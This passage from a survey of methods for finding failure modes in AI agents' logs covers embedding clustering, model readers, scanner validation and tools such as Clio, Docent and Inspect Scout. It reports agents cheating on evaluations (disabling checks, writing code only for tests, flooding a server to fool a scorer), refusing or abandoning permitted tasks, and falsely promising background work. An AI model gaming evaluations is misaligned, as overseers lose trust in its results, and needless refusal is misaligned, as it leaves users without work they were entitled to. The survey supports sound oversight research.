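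Finding dense regions is also harder in hundreds of dimensions, where the distances between texts tend to be similar, so people often reduce each vector to a few numbers first. BERTopic, a popular tool for grouping texts, does this by default and then runs HDBSCAN. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had a model that handles images and text explain each failure of a kitchen robot, then tried grouping the explanations with BERTopic. The two largest clusters had 41 and 38 members. Typical words in one included "water", "mug", "pot" and "sink", and in the other "egg", "bowl", "pan" and "potato". A cluster of 12 was about bread and toasters. The clusters seem to follow the objects in the kitchen, even though every text was about a failure.

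Experts had already sorted these failures into eight modes. A model scored how well BERTopic's clusters matched those modes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave them 0.696. The score rose to 0.875 when a language model rewrote the cluster descriptions without moving any failures, so it evidently depends a lot on labelling. Groups made entirely by a language model scored 0.849 on average for a single run and 0.958 after merging several runs. In a separate test that had less to do with labels, Gupta and colleagues assigned each explanation to one of the finished failure modes, either by highest cosine similarity or by asking a language model. Cosine similarity had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 32%, and the language model had 86%. A cluster's name and its members' diagnoses may be too different in style for cosine similarity to match them well.

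### Two-dimensional maps

Analysts often view clusters on a two-dimensional map with a dot for each text, but no such map can preserve all the distances between embeddings. If each embedding has 768 numbers, up to 769 points can be equally far from one another, while on a flat map at most three can. Four equally different failure modes will therefore appear on the map with some closer together than others.

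A two-dimensional map can badly distort the distances between sentences, as the three invented vectors from the first section show. Sentences **a** (2, 2, 1) and **b** (2, 1, 2) were about an unwritten report, and sentence **c** (1, −2, 2) was about a server. In three dimensions, **b** is 1.41 from **a** and 3.16 from **c**. If a plot shows only the first and third numbers, the points are (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), and **b** is exactly 1 from both, so the sentence about the server looks as closely related to **b** as the other sentence about the report does.

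UMAP, one of the most common methods for projecting embeddings onto a map, is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it preserves longer distances less accurately. The sizes of groups on a UMAP plot and the gaps between them therefore mean little, and a different random start can rearrange the groups. An analyst can check whether two groups that look separate really are by comparing the average similarity within and between them in the original vectors. It is usually safer to cluster before projecting and use the map only to browse the results.

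### Clio

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) is a good example of the whole process, although it was built for conversations between people and Claude, not agents' traces. Clio first extracts "facets", which are attributes of a conversation. A program can count some of them directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a model writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. Clio then embeds the answers to one such question and groups them with k-means.

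The question asked about each conversation determines which conversations cluster together. Asking about the topic groups conversations on the same subject, while asking about the user's prompting style brings together quite different ones. For agents' traces, the equivalent would be to ask what the agent got wrong.

Another model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio then groups the clusters into broader clusters, again with k-means and a model, and repeats this to form a hierarchy. In one example, a user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. The conversation's lowest cluster was about technical guidance on developing language models, the next was about machine learning algorithms, and the top one was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Names at the top of a hierarchy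 are often this broad and uninformative, so the lower clusters are a better starting point for an analyst looking for something to fix.

Tamkin and colleagues tried other algorithms but found that k-means worked "surprisingly well". They attribute this to conversations varying continuously rather than forming well-separated clusters. If so, k-means divides a continuous region into neighbourhoods with partly arbitrary borders. They also warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. An analyst who counts only one cluster may therefore underestimate how common that behaviour is.

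K-means also takes little computation, because it compares each vector only with the cluster centres. For 100,000 conversations and 1,000 clusters, that is 100 million comparisons per pass, against about 5 billion to compare every pair. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a total cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, including $45 for the summaries. Agents' traces are often far longer, so summarizing them would probably account for an even larger share of the cost.

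Tamkin and colleagues came closest to failure analysis when they examined Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They clustered a sample of conversations, then compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning another model judged them to be. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the exceptions were easy to pick out. The classifiers often flagged harmless advice on job applications and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The embeddings did not need to represent the classifiers' mistakes for this to work. The same approach could work for agents. Researchers would cluster traces by task, which embeddings do well, then look for clusters with unusually high failure rates.

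### How accurate Clio's clusters are

To test Clio against known answers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages across 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Clio summarised the conversations and grouped them into small clusters without being told the categories. A model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. This placed 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, 84% were placed correctly. Some of those categories overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects probably made the data worse.

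The 94% is good evidence that the small clusters rarely mixed broad subjects, but weaker evidence that they captured finer distinctions. Financial planning and philosophy are much further apart than two reasons an agent might not save a file, and a cluster could mix different questions about financial planning without lowering the accuracy. The test also supplied the 20 categories. When Clio had to create its own top level, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a cluster about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems.

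Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries to be accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some of the requests. This is a concern for agents' traces, which are often long and contain more than one error. In another check, of 5,904 assignments to 183 clusters, an average of 3% of a cluster's members clearly didn't belong. This measures precision, but nobody measured how many conversations that belonged in a cluster had been put in a different one, which matters more for deciding how common a failure is.

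Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't show that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### Clustering Gemini's thoughts

Later projects follow the same steps of summarising, embedding, clustering and naming, but change the inputs. Clio assigns each conversation to one cluster for a given question. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, an exploratory study of Google's Gemini models, instead puts parts of the same conversation into many clusters and treats the model's thoughts as separate data.

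The researchers divided each of 100,000 chats into the user's messages, the model's thoughts and its responses. A language model read one piece at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable features, such as "Backtracks in reasoning" or "Uses bullet points". The researchers embedded every feature, clustered the features of prompts, thoughts and responses separately, and had a model name each cluster after reading 100 randomly chosen members. The 20,000 features they report must be the clusters, because 100,000 chats with three pieces each and at least ten features per piece would produce at least 3 million raw features.

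This design suits traces with several problems. If an agent misread a file and later gave up, the run could appear in a cluster for each error, whereas a single summary might include only one. Separating thoughts from responses is also useful because an agent may consider something in its reasoning and never mention it to the user.

The researchers chose which clusters to look at by having a model rate how interesting each would be to a safety researcher. The highly rated thought clusters included awareness of how many tokens the model could still write, uncertainty about whether a situation was real or a role-play, and getting stuck in infinite loops. The loops are clearly a failure, and they were found without anyone writing a query for them. However, the researchers' instructions for listing features included examples, such as made-up tool calls and awareness of being tested. Although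 the researchers told the model not to stick too closely to these examples, clusters that resemble them are weaker evidence of unaided discovery.

They then tried to predict the model's behaviour from the prompt. For each of the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters, they trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each input a weight. Each regression used the user features present in a chat to predict whether the thought or response feature would occur. This mostly failed. The best F1 score for a thought cluster was 0.78, for estimating someone's age, and the fifth-best was only 0.53. Responses were somewhat easier to predict, with a best score of 0.89 for HTTP status codes. The successes were mostly obvious, such as prompts in Portuguese predicting responses in Portuguese.

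F1 is a demanding measure for rare features. Suppose a thought feature occurs in 1,000 of the 100,000 chats. A predictor that finds 800 of them and wrongly picks out 1% of the other chats has 990 false positives, so its precision is 0.45 and its F1 is 0.57. The inputs were also noisy, because a list of 10 to 20 features leaves out most of what is in a prompt. The result suggests that these features describe what the model wrote but explain little about when it would write it. Given the demanding measure and the noisy inputs, it doesn't show that Gemini's thoughts are unpredictable.

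The researchers call the work preliminary and didn't compare it with other methods. One alternative is to cluster by what happens inside a model. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* compares its method to a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) passes text through a "reader" model and uses such features as the embedding. Each number then has an approximate meaning, so an analyst can cluster by selected properties, which might help keep the task from dominating the clusters. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* applies k-means directly to the internal activity of a small open-weight model, starting with 64 clusters and splitting them until there are 2,048. A model judge could tell real clusters from decoys about 97% of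 the time, compared with 79% for sparse autoencoder features. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* groups a model's possible continuations of a text by both their meaning and the internal computation behind them. This could in principle separate two runs that read alike but were produced by different computations, although it requires access to the model's internals.

### Grouping failures by cause

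ProbeAgent, which embeds a diagnosis of each failed trace, has a grouping method designed for failure modes. Huang and colleagues first join the parts of each diagnosis and a short summary of the failure into one text. They embed this text, subtract the average of all the embeddings in the collection, and scale the result to a length of 1.

Subtracting the average matters because the texts are all about agents failing at tasks and so have a lot in common. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The effect was smaller when Huang and colleagues tried this on real diagnoses of 12 failures, which they had sorted by hand into three modes. Before the subtraction, the average similarity was 0.704 within a mode and 0.656 between modes. Afterwards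 it was 0.027 and −0.135, so the gap grew from 0.048 to 0.162. Subtracting each task's average instead might help remove the influence of the task, though that average would be rough with only a few runs per task.

The program next decides which pairs of failures to link. A model judge labels a sample of pairs as having the same underlying error or different ones, and the program uses these labels to set two similarity thresholds. The upper threshold is the lowest similarity above which the judge labels at least 90% of pairs the same, and the lower threshold is the highest similarity below which it labels at least 98% different. The program automatically links pairs above the upper threshold and doesn't link pairs below the lower one. The judge decides pairs in between, but only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. In the main collection of 1,244 failures, the judge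 had to decide 8,655 of roughly 773,000 possible pairs. The upper threshold was 0.568 in that collection and 0.630 in a collection of 664 failures, so a threshold from one collection may not suit another.

A simple program would now treat every set of connected failures as a group. This leads to chaining, where A and C end up in the same group because both resemble B, even though they have little in common. In an invented example, agent A never tries to save its report, agent B gets an error when saving and stops, and agent C gets the same error and tries again until it runs out of time. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between A and B and 0.7 between B and C. Geometrically, this guarantees only that the similarity between A and C is at least 0.13, and in this example it is 0.15. With a few more links, the similarity between the two ends of the chain could fall below zero.

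Huang and colleagues deal with this by testing each group as a whole. The average similarity over all pairs inside the group, minus the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside it, must be at least a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 0.02 and the most similar outsider has a similarity of 0.55 to one of the three:

- **A, B and C together:** the average inside is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.55. The nearest outsider is also at 0.55, so the difference is 0 and the group fails.
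- **After a cut:** the program removes the weakest link, between B and C. C is now an outsider, and its similarity to B is 0.7. The average inside the remaining pair is 0.8, so the difference is 0.1 and A and B stay together.

C becomes a group of one, and groups of one don't have to pass the test. If a larger group still fails after a split, the program removes more links and tests the parts again.

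The test is strict because it compares the average similarity within a group with the highest similarity between any member and any outsider. A group of ten failures with an average similarity of 0.6 does not pass if one outsider has a similarity of 0.59 to one member. Each cut also turns former members into outsiders that are still similar to the group. If A and B had a similarity of 0.71 instead of 0.8, it would have been only 0.01 above their highest similarity to C, and all three would have ended up alone. A common failure with many variations could easily be split up this way, even if a person would regard the variations as the same mistake.

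For each group, a model then writes a description that must fit every member and exclude the 15 most similar non-members. This step failed for 29 of the 565 groups in the main collection, leaving 536 descriptions.

### What each part of the method contributes

Huang and colleagues tested variations of the method on a separate set of 961 failures, with a margin of 0.05. They set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. A model then matched each set-aside failure to a group using the groups' descriptions, and the judge compared the failure with the first member of that group. Agreement is the share of matches that the judge confirmed.

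| Variation (961 failures, margin 0.05) | Groups | Pairs judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 7,449 | 91.8% |
| No test of whole groups | 23 | 7,449 | 78.0% |
| Fixed thresholds | 500 | 6,789 | 90.8% |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 506 | 2,614 | 93.3% |
| 30 nearest neighbours | 505 | 14,297 | 92.4% |
| Single threshold, no judge | 500 | 0 | 92.1% |

Testing whole groups clearly matters, because without it, chaining merged 505 groups into 23, one of which contained 650 of the 961 failures. The other differences are too small to interpret because they all fall within the margin of error. With at most 240 held-out failures, that margin is about three percentage points either way around 92%.

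The last row is probably the most useful result. With a single similarity threshold and no judge verdicts on individual links, agreement was 92.1%, practically the same as with the full method. Most of the complicated steps for linking pairs seem to add little once whole groups are tested, so a team with little money for model calls could reasonably leave them out.

The agreement figures need some caution. They exclude failures that matched no description, so a method could score well by matching only the easy cases. The same model matched the failures and judged the matches, so any systematic error it makes would affect both steps. Even the version with 650 failures in one group scored 78% (70.7% when Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluation), which seems high for such a poor grouping. Human checks of a sample of descriptions from the main collection are better evidence of the descriptions'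 quality.

### Groups with one member

The margin controls how similar failures must be to count as the same. Raising it produces more groups and leaves more failures on their own:

| Failures | Margin | Groups | Groups with one member | Groups shared by several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,244 (main collection) | 0.02 | 565 | 361 (64%) | 27 |
| 1,244 (main collection) | 0.05 | 659 | 75% | 13 |
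| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 381 (75%) | 11 |
| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 627 (94%) | 0 |

The main collection covers 22 configurations, each a model in a particular scaffold. Agreement in that collection was nearly the same with a margin of 0.02 (88.5%) as with 0.05 (89.3%). Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 because it produced more groups that several configurations shared.

They count a description as a failure mode if at least one failure supports it. The first section defines a failure mode as an error that recurs across runs, so an error that appears once is only a candidate. At most 204 of the 536 descriptions can meet that definition, because only 204 groups have more than one member. Those groups contain 883 of the 1,244 failures, or 71%, so most failures resemble at least one other, even though most groups have only one member.

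Even a group with several members may not show recurrence in the usual sense. One failed run can contribute several errors, and the agents attempted each task three times. ProbeAgent also builds new tasks to see whether an error comes back, and failures on those tasks go into the same collection. Five failures in a group could therefore come from one agent on a few closely related tasks, so group sizes don't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

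A group of one may, however, be an artefact of the strict test. Huang and colleagues also sorted the 961 failures into eight fixed categories. The category for incomplete work contained 264 failures, which their own method had spread over 163 groups. "Incomplete work" is too broad to suggest a repair, but groups averaging 1.6 failures look too narrow to help an engineer decide what to fix first. There may be no correct level of detail. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose failures can be clustered in different but equally useful ways.

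HDBSCAN can't return a cluster of one, so it would either label these 361 failures as noise or add them to larger clusters. K-means with a small k would merge nearly all of them into larger groups. Depending on the method, an analyst could report 361 distinct failure modes, 361 outliers, or a few dozen common problems from the same diagnoses. An analyst who claims that a failure recurs should therefore report how many separate runs, tasks and configurations it occurred in, and the settings that produced the group.

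Single-member groups are still worth keeping because an analyst can use the error's description to search other traces, including those of successful runs, which ProbeAgent doesn't diagnose. Finding the same error in several unrelated runs is evidence of a failure mode that clustering alone would have missed.

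## Language models as readers of traces

Embeddings show which texts are similar, but an analyst still has to work out whether those texts share a mistake. The main alternative is a model reader, a language model that reads each trace and judges whether a particular failure occurred, using a rubric that describes what counts as an instance. A second model call then groups the answers. Researchers also call model readers judges, reviewers or autograders. A program that runs one over many traces is called a scanner.

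### One rubric, two steps

A rubric for the missing report might read:

> Did the agent finish without saving a file that the user asked for? Answer yes if the file is not in the requested place at the end, even if the agent tried to save it. Answer no if the user withdrew the request. Cite the step where the agent should have saved the file, and explain in one sentence what happened instead.

The program sends this rubric to the model once for each trace, along with the trace. Five invented runs might produce these answers:

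| Run | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Planned to write report.txt but finished without a call to write it. |
| 2 | Yes | Wrote report.txt to a temporary folder. |
| 3 | Yes | Got "permission denied" when writing the file and gave up. |
| 4 | No | Wrote report.txt to the requested folder. |
| 5 | Yes | Put the table in its closing message and never created the file. |

In the second step, one call receives the four explanations marked "yes" and an instruction to group them by cause. Runs 1 and 5 go together because neither agent tried to write the file, and runs 2 and 3 each get their own group.

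This has two advantages over embeddings. The reader has the whole trace, so it can detect a missing step. The analyst can also choose the basis for the groups, whereas embeddings tend to group by task regardless of what the analyst wants. But the second call receives only the explanations, so it can't correct the reader's mistakes about the cause.

### Cost, length, repeatability and wording

A model reader has to read every trace again for each new rubric, whereas a team can embed its traces once and search them many times at almost no extra cost. In the cybersecurity study described in the first section, UK AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long, failed traces for one statement, or about 33p each. Checking all 6,390 traces at that rate would cost about £2,130 per statement, though many were shorter and would cost less. Putting several questions in one prompt would save money, but Dubois and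 colleagues list the effect on accuracy as an open question.

Long traces also make language models less reliable as readers. Models often overlook material in the middle of a long input, and some traces don't fit into a model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). UK AISI first had a model read whole traces, then got more reliable results by giving it single messages. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) reports a similar result from the company's own tests on Tau-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A model that read whole traces caught 55% of the failed runs. When it also received notes on each step, it caught 72%. Atla sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in the result, but it checked the answers against the benchmark's record of which runs failed.

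A language model that reads only one message at a time, though, can't detect that the agent never saved its report. Giving the model the whole trace with notes on each step, as Atla did, is a reasonable compromise if the trace fits in its context window.

An embedding model returns practically the same vector each time for the same text, but a model reader may change its answer. Setting the reader's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next token, reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Dubois and colleagues also list the amount of variation between runs as an open question. The grouping step is probably less repeatable than the reading step, because a second run can change the categories themselves as well as what goes into them.

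Small differences in the prompt's wording can also change the results. UK AISI told its reader to mark a statement as present even if the same message contradicted it, so an agent that wrote "this can't be solved, but I'll try one more thing" would count as having said that the task was impossible. Dubois and colleagues' readers sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, until the team made the prompt clearer. The choice of model matters too. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as the reader to check whether models' final answers matched their reasoning, and found the choice "consequential". Embedding searches are also sensitive to a query's wording, but a poor query is easy to replace.

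### Docent and Analysis Plans

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing traces, in March 2025 as a way to find broken tasks, scaffold faults and unexpected behaviour within minutes. A user typed a rubric, a language model judged each run against it, and Docent clustered the results.

Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as a primary workflow and has replaced it with the Analysis Plan. It keeps the feature's documentation for people with saved searches. Transluce explains in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) that coding agents can now do much of the analysis, but they may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a misleading story, and the final report shows none of this. Transluce wanted people to be able to check each step, a reason that has little to do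 with the quality of the clusters.

An Analysis Plan is a short program, usually written by a coding agent, that Docent displays as a series of steps. A person can review the plan and approve it before the model calls begin. It has two main kinds of step:

- **Query steps** filter, join or count data with DQL, Docent's version of the database language SQL. They don't use a language model, so the same query on the same data gives the same table.
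- **Reading steps** send the rows of such a table to a language model, with one call for each row.

In an example from Transluce, a query returns 100 traces, and a reading step makes 100 calls, one per trace. A second query collects the answers into a single row, so the next reading step makes only one call, which receives all the answers and clusters them. Transluce also suggests clustering again within each category until the groups are specific enough for a developer to act on.

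In one demonstration, a query selected 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a set of software repair tasks, and GPT-5.5 read each run for signs of cheating. Transluce says this process found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. The demonstration shows that the process is quick, but it doesn't test GPT-5.5's accuracy.

A model reading traces can cite the passage behind each claim so that a person can open it, but at each step it can cite only the material it received directly. If it received 100 explanations in the clustering step, it can cite those explanations but not the traces behind them, so the person has to open an explanation and follow its citation to the trace. A citation shows only where the evidence is, and the model may have misinterpreted that evidence.

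Docent also stores the results of each step and reuses them if nothing has changed, so extending a plan takes little extra computation. But getting the same result twice isn't evidence that the reader is consistent, because the second result may be a stored copy of the first.

### Inspect Scout and how to validate a scanner

Inspect Scout, which UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs, is an open-source tool for running scanners over thousands of traces. A scanner can be a simple text search or a language model that reads the traces. The recommended process has seven stages: define the purpose, organise the traces, read some of them, refine the question, design a scanner, validate it and use the results.

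Dubois and colleagues illustrate the process with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which some agents had done unexpectedly badly. They read a few traces and saw that agents were declining to take key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals, but agents phrased others differently. The team therefore wrote a rubric with four labels:

- **No refusal:** the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
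- **Partial refusal:** it shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- **Indirect refusal:** it avoids the task without explicitly refusing.
- **Critical refusal:** it refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

The scanner read whole traces, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Dubois and colleagues also recommend having the language model that reads a trace give its explanation before its label and cite the relevant passage, because these models sometimes report content that isn't in the trace.

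To validate a scanner, an analyst runs it, selects some of its results, has people label the same traces without seeing the scanner's answers, and compares the two sets of labels. The selection should include examples of every label, uncertain cases, and traces in which the scanner found nothing.

In the Cybench example, the scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal occurred on 400 traces, and 99.0% of its four-way labels were correct. These results are excellent, but a single researcher labelled the traces, and refusals are among the easier behaviours to recognise. Dubois and colleagues also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and attribute the results to Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced them. This matters because they advise validating the whole setup again whenever the model changes.

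After seeing the results, the team widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, then checked the revised scanner against the same validation set. This is a good way to improve a rubric, but it makes the second score less trustworthy because the team revised the definition in response to those traces. A fresh set of labelled traces would give a fairer estimate.

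Selecting traces by label can also make a scanner's recall look higher than it is, because each unflagged trace in the validation set represents more of the collection than each flagged trace does. Suppose a scanner flags 500 of 10,000 traces, and people find 90 real instances among 100 flagged traces and 2 among 100 unflagged ones. Recall is 98% in the validation set but about 70% in the whole collection.

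### Refusals in 6,390 cybersecurity traces

UK AISI's study, in which model B4 apologised thousands of times, used a model reader as one of several checks. Staff first read a sample of failed traces from ten tasks and noted what looked odd. They then counted messages and tool calls across the whole collection, and ran keyword searches and the model reader on a subset. The reader, GPT-4.1, received one message and one statement at a time and reported only whether the message contained the statement or an equivalent. It did not read the agents' hidden reasoning.

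Besides B4's outright refusals, the study found "soft refusals", in which an agent began a task and later stopped engaging with it. Some agents declared the task impossible, while others asked the user for help or gave the user instructions. On unsolved tasks, the reader found statements like these in 20–60% of the messages from models B1, B2 and B3. A1 also gave up on tasks. One of its messages began "My dearest friend" and lamented the team's "valiant and unrelenting efforts".

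Simple counts supported part of this finding. On ten tasks that no model solved, long messages from A1, B2 and B3 tended to appear where their tool calls had stopped. This evidence didn't depend on GPT-4.1's judgement, so it makes the reported soft refusals more believable.

A keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's traces and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%, yet the model reader found almost no problem statements in B5's messages. This may be because the search counted traces while the reader counted messages. One refusal in a trace with 400 messages is enough for the search to count the whole trace, but it is only 0.25% of the messages. The reader also processed only some of the traces.

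UK AISI checked the language model reader by looking at some of its positive and negative results, and acknowledged that a statistical validation would have been better. The reader's percentages are therefore rough. The finding that B4 didn't attempt many of its tasks is much more reliable, because it came from the length of the traces and the repeated text in them.

### Cheating in CAISI's evaluations

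The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old traces for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how it works in practice. For example, an agent might look up the answer online or satisfy the automatic scorer without solving the problem.

According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models reviewed each trace. Their prompt included the task's score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric for the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude and an "other" category for unexpected kinds of cheating. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average of at least 5. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as 0, one reviewer alone can raise the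 average only to 3.3, so at least two must report cheating. This removes many false alarms, but also any real case that only one reviewer noticed.

Hamin and Edelman report how often an agent solved a task by cheating:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
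| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Overwhelmed a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o sent a server endless random data until it stopped responding, which the scorer accepted as a successful attack. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined tried to guess a secret answer on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded.

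The SWE-bench figures correspond to seven cases in about 2,490 runs. A small random sample would probably have missed them all, so a model reader was useful here. There should be few false positives because people checked every reported case of successful cheating. CAISI didn't measure how many cases its reviewers missed, so the percentages are lower bounds.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it developed this system by trial and error. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for instance, any internet search, because people could discard false alarms but would never see missed cases. Staff also used traces on which the reviewers disagreed to clarify the rubric. On hacking challenges, reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, but became much more reliable when given the intended solution. A team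 that studies agents in ordinary use may not have an intended solution to provide.

### Using worsening sentiment to choose conversations

Running even a good model reader on every conversation is too expensive when there are millions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reactions to narrow the search. Language models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it, and explained what had gone wrong. Models then clustered these explanations. OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed this.

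Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. If readers are equally accurate on both kinds of conversation, they would find about twice as many violations for the same amount of reading by selecting conversations with worsening sentiment. But Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 98% of the selected ones would still contain none.

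One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data and was annoyed when it deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake would have been hard to recognise without the user's reaction. Another user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but couldn't. The method is weaker when a user is happy with a bad answer. It also won't transfer directly to agents that run for hours without a person present. Repeated error messages might substitute for user reactions, but that would need its own test.

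The clusters reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5's less conversational tone compared with GPT-4o. Sheahan calls this a sanity check. It is useful, but it doesn't show how reliable the unfamiliar clusters are. On a separate set of conversations labelled by experts, GPT-5 was a better reader than o3, which was better than o1. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because OpenAI had added problem cases to that set.

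### One large prompt or embedded critiques

Once a language model has written its explanations, or critiques, an analyst can group them by putting them all into one prompt or by embedding them and clustering the vectors. Atla compared the two methods on critiques of agents' errors. It adjusted both to produce between five and ten clusters and had a language model describe them. A model judge rated 87.5% of the descriptions from the embedding method as specific, compared with 54.7% from the single prompt. For example, the single prompt produced a vague pattern about "inappropriate handoffs", while the embedding method separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand over to a support agent.

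This is a vendor's test of its own approach, and specificity is only one quality of a good group, since a specific description can still be wrong about half of the group's members. With embeddings, the model also described one cluster at a time, while the single-prompt method formed and described all the groups at once. Describing each cluster separately could account for some of the difference.

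The judge is another problem. Atla reports that its recall was 0.714 on a small set of examples. If that means it recognised 71.4% of specific descriptions, it could hardly have rated 87.5% of all descriptions as specific unless it accepted nearly all the vague ones too. Its recall was probably higher in the main test, but in that case the small set is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

In the kitchen-robot study by Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, a language model's groups matched the experts' categories better than BERTopic's embedding clusters did. But that gap disappeared once a language model rewrote the cluster descriptions, so it also came largely from wording. The two studies don't show which method groups failures better.

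Embeddings have practical advantages for large or growing collections. A prompt can hold only so many critiques, and 10,000 critiques of 50 tokens each would take up 500,000 tokens. Atla can also assign a new critique to an existing cluster without calling a model again. When it reclusters the whole collection, it matches old clusters with new ones to maximize the total number of shared members, so a team can track a failure over time. A single prompt might return a different set of categories each time.

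Atla's work with human annotators suggests that the critiques need at least as much care as the grouping. People read about 50 failed traces and agreed strongly on where the errors were (Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.865), but hardly at all on which label from a fixed list to give them (0.094). When Atla sorted their free-form critiques into categories afterwards, agreement was 0.759, so it seems better to have a reader describe each error first and group the descriptions later. But people agreed with only 64.3% of the model reader's critiques, compared with 88.5% of the locations it flagged, and neither grouping method can correct a wrong critique.

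### Combining search and reading

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a Scale AI system that combines search with model readers. Agents called scouts search the collection by words and meaning, read a sample of traces, typically 50 to 200, and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one pattern on all or a large part of the collection. A cheaper model reads the traces and records whether the relevant feature is present, and ordinary code compares groups of runs, such as successful and failed ones. The final report includes only patterns that an investigator has confirmed.

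The scouts' instructions include a good way to search for omissions. A scout imagines what an agent would have written if it had taken the missing step, searches for that text, and compares the runs that match with those that don't. In the case of the missing report, it would search for a successful call to write the file and then look at the runs without one.

Six software engineers used one of the system's reports to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets, raising its pass rate from 27.0% to an average of 57.4%. Another six used a report from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had divided the work among similar subagents but lacked the shared store of data. They averaged 43.2%. Everyone in a group read the same report, so one unusually good or bad report could explain the difference. On a harder set of professional tasks, the averages were 20.5% and 18.4%, a difference that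 was not statistically significant. Twelve experts who rated individual findings scored the two systems almost equally, but agreed little with one another.

Manglik and colleagues also removed parts of the system and let a coding agent make the repairs. The repaired agent solved 34 of 144 professional tasks with the full system and 19 without the tool that uses a model to read each trace. Removing other parts left it at 30 to 32, which is within the noise. Reading each trace therefore seems to matter most, though each figure comes from a single trial. They didn't test the system without its vector search. They compared the system with clustering, but the clustering used 40 to 60 hand-chosen features of each trace, so the comparison provides little evidence about clustering embeddings.

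For a few hundred traces, an analyst can usually afford to have a model read everything, and adding an embedding search would only risk missing instances. Searching first and having the model read only the results makes sense when there are many more traces, or many rubrics to apply. At 33p per trace, reading 1,000 selected traces instead of all 6,390 would reduce the cost of one rubric from about £2,130 to £330. However, both steps miss some instances. If the search finds 80% of the affected traces and the model recognises 90% of those, the combined recall is 72%. The analyst should therefore also have the model read a random sample of the traces that the search left out.

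When an exact filter is available, it is better than an embedding search. For example, a database query can list every run with no file-writing call, and a language model can then read those runs and decide which agents should have written a file. A single prompt is enough to group a few hundred explanations. For thousands, or to track the same failures from month to month, it is more practical to embed the explanations, cluster them and have a model describe each cluster.

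## Testing whether a cluster is a real failure mode

A cluster can have a clear description and still contain failures that only look alike. Suppose a model has grouped 40 traces under "never saved the file". To find out whether this is a failure mode, an analyst can make five checks, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. People who read the traces agree on the label.
2. The description correctly sorts failures that played no part in writing it.
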